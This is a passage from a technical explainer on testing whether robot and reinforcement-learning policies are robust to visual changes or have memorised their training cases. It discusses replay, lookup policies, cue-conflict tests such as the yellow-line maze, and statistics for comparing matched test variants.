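In the earlier example of pushing a box, the right force was 1 on slippery floors and 3 on rough floors, and the two kinds of floor were equally common. A policy that could not tell them apart did best with a force of 2, for an average penalty of 1. If the floor's colour is correlated with its friction, a texture test can rank two policies in the wrong order.

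Suppose that 90% of slippery floors are white and 90% of rough floors are dark. The best force on a white floor is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and on a dark floor it is 2.8. A policy that follows this rule has an average penalty of

0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36,

far better than 1. Now a tester paints the floors at random, so that colour no longer has anything to do with friction. The same policy's average penalty rises to

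0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.64,

while the policy that ignores colour still has a penalty of 1. In the test it looks like the better policy, although it does almost three times as badly on ordinary floors. The rule based on colour stays ahead for as long as colour matches friction on more than 70% of the floors where the robot works.

Ignoring appearance is therefore a fault if appearance carries information about the physics where the policy will be used, the best action depends on that information, and the policy can't get it another way in time. Stripes on a mug fail the first condition because they don't indicate its weight or grip. A white road meets all three conditions. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a driving system that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, and slows down and adjusts its braking when it detects less traction. The same behaviour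 would lower a policy's score on navdream's generated snow.

For a change like snow, a tester can still learn something from the mismatched cells if the simulation includes friction and the score counts what happens on slippery roads. A good planner would slow down on a road that only looks icy, then speed up again once its wheels gripped. It would lose some time there, but the same caution would let it stop safely on real ice.

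## Telling robustness from memorisation

A policy can also be unaffected by a new texture because it has memorised its training cases. Its success rate then stays the same across textures, as a robust policy's would. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change something besides the texture, and the right change depends on what the policy has memorised.

### Three kinds of memorisation

Some policies rely on details of the training images, such as the red of the mug or a timer in the corner of a game. Others work like a lookup table, matching the current image to the most similar training image and repeating the movement recorded with it. A policy can also replay a fixed movement that hardly depends on the image.

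The table shows what to expect from each kind of policy if a robot has learned to lift the red mug.

| | New texture on the mug | Mug moved 10 cm | Mug removed | Image blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | Lifts the mug | Lifts the mug | Does not reach for the old position | Fails |
| Reliance on a detail (the red) | Fails | Lifts the mug, because the red moves with it | Does not reach for the old position | Fails |
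| Lookup | Lifts the mug if the best match still shows a mug in the same place | Repeats the movement for the most similar training image | Repeats a training movement | Repeats a training movement, probably the wrong one |
| Replay | Lifts the mug | Reaches for the old position | Closes the gripper on air at the old position | Lifts the mug |

Real policies can combine robustness and memorisation, and the detail a policy relies on need not be on the mug. A policy that uses a poster on the wall to locate the mug will still lift a striped one, but will reach for the old position when the mug moves.

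If the policy still grasps after the mug is removed, that is weaker evidence that it is replaying a memorised motion than it seems. The operator grasped something in every demonstration, so no training example shows the policy what to do when there is nothing to grasp. Success with a blank image is strong evidence that the policy does not need the image, but failure is weak evidence that it does, because a blank image is unlike anything in training and may disrupt even a policy that normally replays.

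### Why replay passes a texture test

A policy that performs the same sequence of movements regardless of the image is blind, so its performance gap under a purely visual shift is exactly zero. An agent in the KAGE game that jumped at every step, for example, had no gap.

The success rate can still be high if the starting positions vary little. Say the gripper succeeds when the mug is within 2 cm of the expected spot, and the mug's position varies around that spot with a standard deviation of σ in each horizontal direction. The chance of success is

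1 − exp(−2² / (2σ²)).

When the mug's position varies with σ = 1 cm, replay succeeds 86% of the time, whether the mug is red, striped or brick-textured. At σ = 5 cm, its success rate falls to 8%. A benchmark that always puts the mug in nearly the same place can therefore give replay a high score and a perfect result for robustness to texture.

### How training leaves the choice of cue open

Reliance on a detail is possible because training can't separate a cue that always holds from one that happened to hold. Song and colleagues' linear model, which earlier showed this for a single action, also shows what happens over several steps. Let s be a cart's distance from a mark. An action a moves the cart to s + a, so the correct action is −s. The policy receives two numbers, s and θs, and outputs

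−[αs + (1 − α)θs].

After one step the cart is at

s′ = (1 − α)(1 − θ)s.

Training with θ = 1 does not determine α, because s′ is then zero for every α. If θ = −1 in the test, s′ = 2(1 − α)s, and only α = 1 gives the correct action. The cart's distance from the mark then doubles at every step if α = 0, but halves if α = 0.75, falling below a thousandth of its initial value after ten steps. The policy with α = 0.75 would look robust if judged by its success rate, although it gives a quarter of its weight to the unreliable number.

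Training on both values of θ removes the ambiguity. If θ = −1 in a fraction p of the episodes and the penalty is the square of s′, the average penalty is 4p(1 − α)²s², which is lowest only at α = 1. The gradient towards α = 1 is proportional to p, so if θ = −1 in only 1% of episodes, training takes about fifty times as long to settle as with an even split. This may help explain why agents in CrafterOODapp coped worse with rarer appearances.

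Two variants are enough here because the policy has only one weight to determine. In Song and colleagues' linear experiments, each observation had 100 reliable numbers and 1,000 that changed meaning between variants. Each variant supplies 100 equations for the 1,100 weights behind each output, so determining them takes at least 11 variants. The gap between training and test grew roughly with the square root of the number of unreliable inputs.

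### Sonic's scoreboard

The Sonic agents that learned from only the scoreboard and timer could not see the character, the enemies or the ground, so they could only have learned which buttons to press at each reading of the display. Their reliance on an image detail therefore amounted to replaying memorised button presses, with the timer as the clock. Changing the textures of the clouds or the ground would not reveal this, because the timer would run as before.

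Song and colleagues also measured how much the scoreboard affected agents that received the full image. They trained agents on 47 levels until the reward reached 5,000, then tested them on 11 new levels. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small image network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper IMPALA network. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real. But the test reward was still about a quarter of the training reward, so the scoreboard accounts for only a small part of the drop. The new levels also have different layouts.

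### How much a network can memorise

Song and colleagues also designed a test that an agent can pass only by memorising. They removed f, the part of the observation that stays the same across levels, and gave the policy only g, the part that varies. In each level, a network with random weights turned the latent state into an image. Each level encodes the state differently, so no general rule can decode every level's images.

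The underlying task was a linear control problem, in which the policy must hold a system near a target without using too much force.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Levels it could memorise |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30, but not 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2, but not 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | Fewer than 2 |

The largest of the three networks memorised least and generalised best to new CoinRun levels, while NatureCNN generalised worst. Song and colleagues infer that the extra layers lead training towards simpler solutions, even though a larger network can store more. The deeper networks may instead have memorised less because they were harder to train on these artificial images.

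The test measures what a network can memorise when the image contains no reliable cue, so it does not show that NatureCNN would memorise 30 levels if there were one. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a larger policy is more likely to have memorised its training cases.

### What LIBERO-PRO found

LIBERO-PRO applies several of these tests to robots. Zhou and colleagues ran three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, on altered LIBERO tasks, with 50 episodes per task. They used four trained versions of OpenVLA, one for each group of tasks, and one version each of π0 and π0.5.

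| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Colour, texture and size of objects | Fairly stable, though uneven across models and tasks |
| Wording of the instruction | Fairly stable, though also uneven |
| Background and lighting | Depended on the model and the scene |
| Positions of objects | Near-total failure, except for π0.5 on some tasks |
| The task itself | Near-total failure |

π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes on the Goal tasks after objects had moved, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Zhou and colleagues also moved an object by increasing distances. Success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero soon after the displacement passed 0.2 units, and π0.5 lasted until about 0.4.

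Some of the evidence comes from individual episodes. Told to put the salad dressing in the basket, the robot took a can of alphabet soup when one stood in the dressing's place, and closed its gripper on air when nothing stood there. When the instruction was a string of random letters, the robot still moved the salad dressing, along almost the same path as before.

This is why Zhou and colleagues interpret stability under object changes as overfitting. If the robot makes the same movement when the bottle is missing, its success with a recoloured bottle is no evidence that it recognised the bottle. The argument is sound for a policy that behaves this way, but the examples come from one task and are given without rates, so they don't show how often each model does this. The result with random letters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the image alone is enough to identify the task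 if a scene has only ever gone with one task.

The object changes don't isolate texture either, because they alter colour, texture and size together. Success could drop because a bottle of a different size is harder to grip. A stable success rate is easier to interpret, since a policy that copes with all three changes together probably copes with a new texture alone.

The paper's introduction describes severe sensitivity to small changes in the instruction, but its results describe stability under rewording. The exact rates also need caution, because *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a corrected version of the code that loads the altered tasks.

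Later models score well above zero. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports 62.2% overall on LIBERO-PRO for a model that estimates distances and shapes. But an overall score includes the easier kinds of change, so it does not show how well the model follows a moved object. The weakness of the original LIBERO benchmark is now well established. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists shortcuts among four ways a benchmark score can mislead, and LIBERO failed several of its checks.

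### Replay or limited range

A policy that fails when the mug is moved is not necessarily replaying a memorised trajectory. It might locate the mug correctly and still fail 20 cm away because the arm never went there in its demonstrations. In that case, it should follow small displacements and get worse as the distance grows, whereas a policy replaying a trajectory should go to the old position every time.

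Replay of a fixed movement does not explain Zhou and colleagues' own measurements well. If their units are metres, as is usual in robot simulators, OpenVLA and π0 still sometimes succeeded when objects were well over 2 cm from their usual place, where a fixed movement would miss them.

A success rate can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict failure at long distances. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, therefore recorded where the gripper first closed. They moved a bowl, a wine bottle and a box of cream cheese, each to six new positions, and left the old positions empty. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the moved object.

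| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 40 episodes, or 100 in the last column. Each explanation seems to be right for some of the models. π0.5 and π0-FAST follow objects over a limited range. The bottom three models almost never follow them, as expected if they are replaying memorised actions.

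OpenVLA-OFT is one policy that passes a texture test but fails when the object moves. In LIBERO-Plus, it lost less than five points when the table and surroundings had new textures, and a tester who saw only that result would probably have called it robust.

These models solve many tasks, so something must select which movement they replay. Zhang and colleagues identified it by requesting a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place that the scene's original task required, so the scene selected the movement. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in training, so the instruction selected it. Replay may therefore not pass every texture test, because if the scene selects the movement, a drastic enough change of texture could make the model replay the wrong one.

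π0.5 combines recall with real use of the image. Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one and blocked different connections inside the network. With nothing blocked, the gripper first closed on the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. When they stopped the instruction from influencing the image processing, this fell to 0. When they instead stopped the instruction from influencing the movements directly, it rose to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without that direct influence. The network had therefore learned two ways to choose a destination, which agreed throughout training and conflicted only once the object moved.

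Strengthening the influence of the image and removing the direct influence raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8% on one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects, without further training. π0.5 was therefore able to move the arm to the new place in many of the cases where it had failed.

### The August 2026 retest

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues used LIBERO-PRO to test how far new skills carry over (*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, August 2026). They trained π0.5 on a single demonstration of each task. In a second version, they added reinforcement learning with a small network that corrects the movements.

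Two of the results resemble those from 2025. On five tasks, changing the objects' appearance lowered the success rate of the version that used only reinforcement learning from 88.7% to 82.0%. When two objects swapped places, it scored 0% on all five. Smaller displacements, however, caused a gradual decline. The next table gives average success rates on three tasks, with objects moved to random points within a given distance. It also includes a version of π0.5 trained on 50 demonstrations.

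| Training | Within 5 cm | Within 10 cm | Within 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 10.4% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| One demonstration and reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 35.6% | 14.2% |
| 50 demonstrations | 79.3% | 63.3% | 24.7% |

The points are spread evenly over a disc, so a fixed movement that tolerates an error of 2 cm could succeed at no more than (2/5)² = 16% of the points within 5 cm, 4% within 10 cm and 1% within 20 cm. The two stronger versions do far better than that, so they must adjust to where the object is.

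The disc also means that many of the "20 cm" displacements were much shorter. A quarter of the points within 10 cm are also within 5 cm. If we subtract their share, the version with reinforcement learning succeeded in about 26% of episodes with displacements between 5 and 10 cm, and in about 7% with displacements between 10 and 20 cm. (This ignores the slightly larger rotations that came with the larger displacements.)

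Kowshik and colleagues extended the range by continuing the reinforcement learning from starting positions that gradually spread out, without new demonstrations. Success within 10 cm rose from 22.7% to 75.3% on a task with two moka pots, almost the same as with 50 demonstrations. On a task with soup and tomato sauce, it rose only from 14.0% to 28.7%, compared with 68.7% for 50 demonstrations.

Limited range therefore explains π0.5's results in the displacement tests, but not those of OpenVLA-OFT, which seldom followed an object even when it was moved less than 20 cm.

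### Policies that work like lookup tables

More varied demonstrations would also help a policy that only matches images. Suppose the demonstrations place a cup at points on a square grid, and the policy succeeds whenever the cup is within 2 cm of one of those points. If the points are 10 cm apart, the policy works over about 13% of the area (π × 2² / 10²). If they are 2.8 cm apart, it works everywhere, and about 120 demonstrations would cover a square 30 cm across. A policy with that much data could reach a cup in a new position without having learned any general rule for reaching.

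He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that a popular type of robot policy works much like this. A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of movements and removes the randomness in steps, guided by the camera images. He and colleagues trained one to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They then measured how closely its movements matched the recordings, with the score

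S = 1 − d(new, nearest) / d(nearest, second nearest),

where d is the average distance between two paths, and "nearest" and "second nearest" are the recorded paths most similar to the new one. If the two recorded paths are 40 mm apart and the new path is 1 mm from the nearest, the score is 0.975. A path halfway between them scores 0.5.

When the cup stood between training positions, the policy's path closely matched one of the four neighbouring recordings. A policy that had learned a general rule would have blended them. The policy performed a recorded movement even when a picture of a cat or a dog replaced the view from the fixed camera.

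These two results are the main support for the argument. He and colleagues also report high scores with unfamiliar objects and shadows in the scene, but in those tests the cup stood in a training position. The recorded movement was therefore correct, so a robust policy would also score close to 1.

The diffusion policy chose the correct recording under five of seven visual disturbances, so a lookup policy can pass many visual tests. Its failures should also look distinctive. If stripes make the image resemble the wrong recording, the robot should reach smoothly for a place where the cup stood in training.

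### When memorisation helps

He and colleagues consider this kind of memorisation an advantage when data are scarce. Thirty demonstrations are too few to learn how the movement should vary with the cup's position, but each recorded movement is known to work. The robot also takes new images after each short sequence of movements and can switch to a better recording, so it can correct some errors.

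To test the idea, they built an explicit lookup table. A network turns the camera images into a short list of numbers, and the robot performs the recorded movement whose numbers are most similar. With the cup in familiar positions, the table and the diffusion policy both completed every trial. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision and used 45.5 MB of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 GB. A simpler table that compared raw pixels completed only 63.3% of trials.

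An explicit table can also raise an alarm when no stored image is similar enough. For a robot near people, a memorising policy that stops in an unfamiliar scene may be safer than one that generalises unpredictably. However, the alarm needs tuning, because with a strict threshold it also went off in scenes where the table had found the correct movement.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may not extend to policies trained on much more data. It also depends on the type of policy. In a later version of the study, presented at ICLR, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) tested two more policies. ACT, the type that Cowling trained from demonstrations alone, produced new movements but was brittle in unfamiliar conditions. GR00T, a vision-language-action model, mixed recorded and new movements.

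### Texture tests that replay cannot pass

A policy that replays a memorised movement passes an ordinary texture test because that movement is still correct. Testers can prevent this by also making a change that requires a different movement.

One way to tell robustness from memorisation is to change an object's weight. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made containers heavier in 23 LIBERO tasks and signalled the change in the image or the instruction. In one case, a white mug appeared full of coffee and its mass rose from 16.5 g to 186.1 g, and π0.5 dropped it. Success rates fell for the heavier objects. Three of the six models lifted them much as before, and the other three changed their movements in response to the new words or pixels rather than the weight. This is consistent with the models replaying memorised movements, but the training data may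 also explain it. LIBERO gives every object the same density, so nothing in its demonstrations links a full mug to greater weight.

Moving the object is a fairer test, because the image shows where it has gone. A tester could place the mug at 20 spots across the table and run both textures at each one. A fixed movement would succeed at only one or two spots. If the policy lifts the red mug at 18 spots and the striped one at 17, neither replay nor reliance on the red can explain the result. If it lifts both mugs only at the usual spot, the gap between textures is again close to zero, but the test doesn't show whether the policy can recognise a striped mug.

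A policy that only looks up demonstrations could still pass if the demonstrations were dense enough. To check for lookup, the tester can put the mug halfway between training positions and compute He and colleagues' similarity score for each texture. A score near 1 would mean that the robot is repeating a recorded demonstration, and a score near 0.5 would mean that it has adjusted its movement to the mug's position.

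## Finding which visual cue a policy follows

A policy that lifts a mug wherever it stands must be using the image, but its success does not show which part it uses. Covering the mug in blue stripes replaces its old colour but keeps its shape, and the mug is still the only object of its size on the table. A policy that still lifts the striped mug may be following its shape, its size or anything that stands out from the table. The Pong agents that track their opponent's paddle would also pass any texture test in which that paddle still follows the ball.

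### What a cue-conflict test measures

A cue-conflict test takes features that always appeared together in training and makes them point to different actions. For the robot trained on a red mug, a tester could put a red box on one side of the table and a blue mug on the other. If the robot reaches for the box, it gives more weight to colour, and if it reaches for the mug, it gives more weight to shape.

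Suppose a policy scores each object, giving 0.9 points for being red and 0.1 for being mug-shaped, and reaches for the object with the most points. It lifts a striped mug that stands alone, because no other object scores higher, so an ordinary texture test shows no drop in success. In the conflict test, it reaches for the red box, but a policy that gives 0.51 points for red and 0.49 for the shape would do the same. The choice shows which cue counts for more with these two objects, but not by how much, or whether the policy ignores the other cue.

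The method comes from research on image classifiers, where the standard test uses pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The shape bias is n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s and n_t count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. One cue may also be easier to see than the other. In one of the standard pictures, elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable, so an answer of "elephant" is weak evidence that the model prefers texture.

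Robot policies can show the same difference between preference and sensitivity. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) tested cases in which the written instruction and a visual cue in the scene specified different tasks, and no model completed the cue's task. Without an instruction, the models completed it in 32.2% to 60.1% of cases. A tester who ran only the conflict cases would have concluded that the cue had no influence, so testing each cue alone is also worthwhile.

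### The yellow-line maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of colour against shape in reinforcement learning, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes, then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. They placed both objects at random, so position favoured neither. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

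Langosco and colleagues present this as an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. The training reward was the same for "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line", so choosing the gem counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant lines.

The comparison also had a flaw, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) discovered when they tried to reproduce it in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws a 512 by 512 pixel image but shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, so a square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the gem about a fifth of the time and the red line about half the time, so the agent often had no line in its image to choose.

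As a rough calculation, suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, choosing at random if it can see both or neither. Only the gem is visible in 40% of levels (0.5 × 0.8), only the line in 10%, and both or neither in the other 50%. The agent would therefore reach the gem 65% of the time. An agent that always went to the gem when it was visible would reach it about 85% of the time. The reported 89% still points to a real preference, but it should be compared with 65% rather than 50%.

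### A thousand retrained agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the maze to make the comparison fair. They redrew the objects in pure colours, because the original line and gem were different shades of yellow and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. The new mazes were all 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested each on 1,000 new levels for every pair of objects.

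Even an agent heading for one object sometimes steps on another by accident. To measure how often, the researchers placed a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they count 80% as a full preference. On this scale, an agent that picks up the gem first in 65% of levels headed for it in about three-quarters of them (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65). The researchers also recorded the length of each episode to tell an agent with a different goal from one that was lost. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random needed 96.

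The first 100 agents differed only in their training seed, which also determined the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

The likely reason is that the agent receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green grids and absent from the blue one. An agent can learn to find the yellow line in either the red or the green grid, and the reward is the same either way.

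| Object on a black background | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the red grid cannot detect a green line on black, so it goes to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that the agents that chose the green line relied on the green grid. But the gem is just as bright in that grid, so brightness alone cannot explain why they preferred the line. They probably also responded to the line's shape, or to something correlated with shape, such as size.

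This account does not yet explain why red and green lines gave such different results. The game's background textures contain more of some colours than others, which could make an object easier to find in one grid than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore trained and tested 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. Because the backgrounds changed in both training and testing, the experiment does not show whether the textures had affected what the agents learned or only what they could detect in the test.

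When agents chose between a red line and a green line on a black background, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have used both shape and colour.

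Another result contradicts the explanation more directly. A red line on black is visible in only one colour channel, so agents trained on it should have had no choice of which channel to use. Yet when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

A finding about one trained agent may therefore not hold for the training method. A researcher who trained a single agent on the yellow line and tested it with a green line could have reported a preference for shape or for colour, depending on the seed. Langosco and colleagues reported the same behaviour across several seeds, and most of the 100 retrained agents also behaved that way with the red line. But that consistency did not indicate that the agents would split when tested with a green line. Rare behaviour is even easier to miss. Of 512 agents trained on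 a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

### When shape outweighs colour

Newer maze agents usually have the opposite preference. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross or a blue ring, then let them choose between pairs of objects for 100 episodes per pair. On average, shape affected the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

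The reversal has several possible causes, since the networks, shapes and colours all differ from those in the yellow-line maze. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history, so the difference between the cross and the diamond could be due to the random seed. The average over many agents is more reliable.

The agents' preferences also depended on earlier training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the first object was a red diamond, later training on a red cross strengthened the agent's preference for red. This agent learned much less about the cross shape than one trained on the red cross alone, because red already led it to the goal and there was little pressure to learn another cue.

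### Colour for picking, shape for placing

A robot policy may rely on different cues at different moments of one task. In *What Matters, When?* (2026), Chavan, Xie and colleagues trained ACT, the policy type from Cowling's study, to pick up an object and place it in a container. They then added competing objects or containers that matched the correct one in colour, in shape or in neither.

With three extra objects of the same colour, the policy picked the right one in only 39.2% of episodes. A random choice among the four would give 25%, so the policy probably made some use of shape. Once it had picked the right object, it lifted it 93.8% of the time and placed it correctly 95.5% of the time, so it could still lift and place objects. With two extra containers of the same shape, it picked the right object 97.5% of the time but then placed it correctly in only 33.9% of cases. A random choice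 among the three containers would give 33.3%, so colour seems to have given it almost no help.

The right object is still present with both its colour and its shape, so a policy that used both cues would always have a correct object to choose. The failures therefore show too much reliance on one cue. Because this is not a strict cue-conflict test, they do not show what the policy would do if it had to choose between colour and shape. Chavan and colleagues also warn that the pattern may be specific to their objects, since they did not try every colour with every shape.

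The training data can change the pattern. Pasting pictures of competitors into the demonstrations raised success with a mixture of competitors from 14.0% to 64.0% on the harder task.

### Do pre-trained models behave differently?

Pre-training on web images or robot data affects how likely a policy is to follow an incidental cue, but does not prevent it from doing so. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, where they made the written instruction conflict with a visual cue. In one experiment, a robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. During training, the background was always brown for the left mat and white for the right. In the test, they swapped the backgrounds, so the instruction to go left appeared with a white background. The policy had seen both backgrounds in training, so an unfamiliar background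 could not explain a failure.

Another experiment used camera angle as the cue. Its design comes from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), which attributed such shortcuts to training data with too little variety. For each model, the table gives the percentage of swapped episodes in which it attempted the task associated with the cue, then the percentage in which it completed the instructed task. Each figure is an average over three training seeds.

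| Model | Camera angle | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 / 10 | 0 / 5 |
| SmolVLA without robot pre-training | 17 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 45 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| MiniVLA | 100 / 0 | not tested |
| π0 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| π0.5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

All the models in a column learned from the same demonstrations, so limited data cannot be the whole explanation. SmolVLA never followed the cue, but it rarely completed the instructed task either, so its score of zero is not evidence of robustness. Results also varied by seed. SmolVLA without robot pre-training followed the camera angle 17% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points, roughly what would result if two seeds never followed the cue and the third followed it half the time. Gerigk and colleagues also developed a training method that discourages reliance on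 such cues. It worked for π0.5 with two seeds, but with the third, the policy still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time.

On a real robot, the background was again a stronger cue than the object. When only the cup's colour conflicted with the instruction, SmolVLA never followed the colour, and the version with the older network followed it in 17.5% of trials. When a blue towel in the background also conflicted with the instruction, these rates rose to 27.5% and 100%, respectively. Each rate comes from a single trained policy.

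Some pre-trained policies use colour when an instruction mentions it. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed identical starting scenes with instructions that named different objects. Ten policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of scenes, below the 16% expected from random choices. In 68% of scenes, they moved the same object whatever the instruction. But in a scene with three colours, π0.5 followed every instruction from 6 of 10 starting states, and another policy, LingBot-VA, did so from all 10.

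An ordinary success rate would hide these fixed preferences. The policies succeeded 77.0% of the time in a scene where the target was the smaller block, which they tended to choose anyway, and 1.2% of the time in one where the target was the block on the plate. In the training tasks that Li and colleagues checked, the preferred block was the one handled first in the demonstrations.

Looking at a network's attention, the weight it gives each part of the image, is not a substitute for behavioural tests, because attention can follow an object when the arm does not. Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle and measured how much attention linked the words "wine bottle" to its new position. In π0.5 this rose from 0% to 30%, yet the arm still usually went to the old place. In π0, which started from the same vision-language network, attention did not follow the bottle. This difference was already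 present after the two models' general robot training, before either had learned the LIBERO tasks.

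## Measuring the gap between matched variants

The gap in success rate between two matched variants can look small or large depending on how the tester calculates it. Its reliability depends on how the tester matches episodes and how many trained policies they test.

### Absolute gap, relative gap and retained performance

If a policy succeeds at rate P₀ in the original version and P₁ in the variant, a tester can report

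absolute gap = P₀ − P₁,

relative gap = (P₀ − P₁) / P₀,

retained performance = P₁ / P₀.

Retained performance is 1 minus the relative gap, so the two measures rank policies in the same order. The absolute gap may rank them differently. A policy that falls from 90% to 70% and a policy that falls from 30% to 10% both lose 20 points, but the first retains 78% of its success and the second retains 33%.

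Absolute gap and retained performance can also rank real models differently. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, reworded instructions and delayed movements. On average, UniVLA's success rate fell 39.3 points from 79.0%, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell 43.9 points from 92.5%. UniVLA therefore retained 50.2% of its success and OpenVLA-OFT retained 52.6%, which makes UniVLA more robust by absolute gap but less robust by retained performance. The measures give the same ranking when models start from the same success rate. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both started at 95.0% and fell to 57.4% and 49.7%, so GR00T-N1.7 did better on every measure.

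A policy that fails in both versions has a small absolute gap. Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents in the KAGE game with four methods that other researchers had developed for learning from images, and none learned to play. These agents succeeded about 1% of the time in the original version, so their success rate could fall by only about 1 percentage point. The standard agent's success rate fell by 83 points when the background changed from black to purple. A ranking from smallest to largest absolute gap would put the four failed methods first, and Cherepanov and colleagues left them out of their results table. The relative gap does not solve this problem, because it is undefined when the success rate in the original version is zero and erratic when that rate is just above zero. If a policy succeeds once in 100 episodes in the original version, its relative gap is 0% with one success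 in the variant and 100% with none.

A policy can also improve in both versions and end up with a larger gap between them. One method that did work in the KAGE game covers random parts of the training images with coloured rectangles. When a filter shifted all the hues, the standard agent fell from 0.86 to 0.01, and the agent trained with rectangles fell from 1.00 to 0.03. The absolute gap was 85 points for the standard agent and 97 for the agent trained with rectangles.

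Ratios make no sense for scores without a natural zero. The return in the KAGE game is usually negative, because the game deducts points for jumping and for lost time. It fell from −117 on black to −1,708 on purple, and dividing the second by the first would give a "retained performance" of about 1,460%. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore report absolute differences for returns and relative differences for success.

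Readers can easily spot these problems if the tester publishes both success rates along with the gap. None of the three measures shows whether the best attainable score also fell.

### Matching the episodes

If a tester runs 100 episodes with a red mug and another 100 with a striped one, the striped mug may happen to start in harder positions. To prevent this, the tester can run every starting state with both mugs, using the same random seed for the simulator and the policy. Chen and colleagues match each disturbed episode to an undisturbed one with the same task, starting state and seed.

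The match is exact only at the start. Once the stripes change a movement, the two episodes diverge, and the same random numbers may affect different events. As with replayed actions, the tester should run the original version twice from the same starting states to count how many outcomes change by chance.

Suppose 100 matched episodes give these results:

| | Succeeds in the variant | Fails in the variant |
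|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the original | 60 | 25 |
| Fails in the original | 5 | 10 |

The success rate is 85% in the original and 65% in the variant, so the absolute gap is 20 points. To find its standard error, give each matched pair a score of 1 if only the original succeeded, −1 if only the variant succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (25 − 5)/100 = 0.20, and the average squared score is (25 + 5)/100 = 0.30. The variance is 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26, so the standard error is

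√(0.26 / 100) = 0.051, or 5.1 points.

With the same success rates from unmatched episodes, it would be

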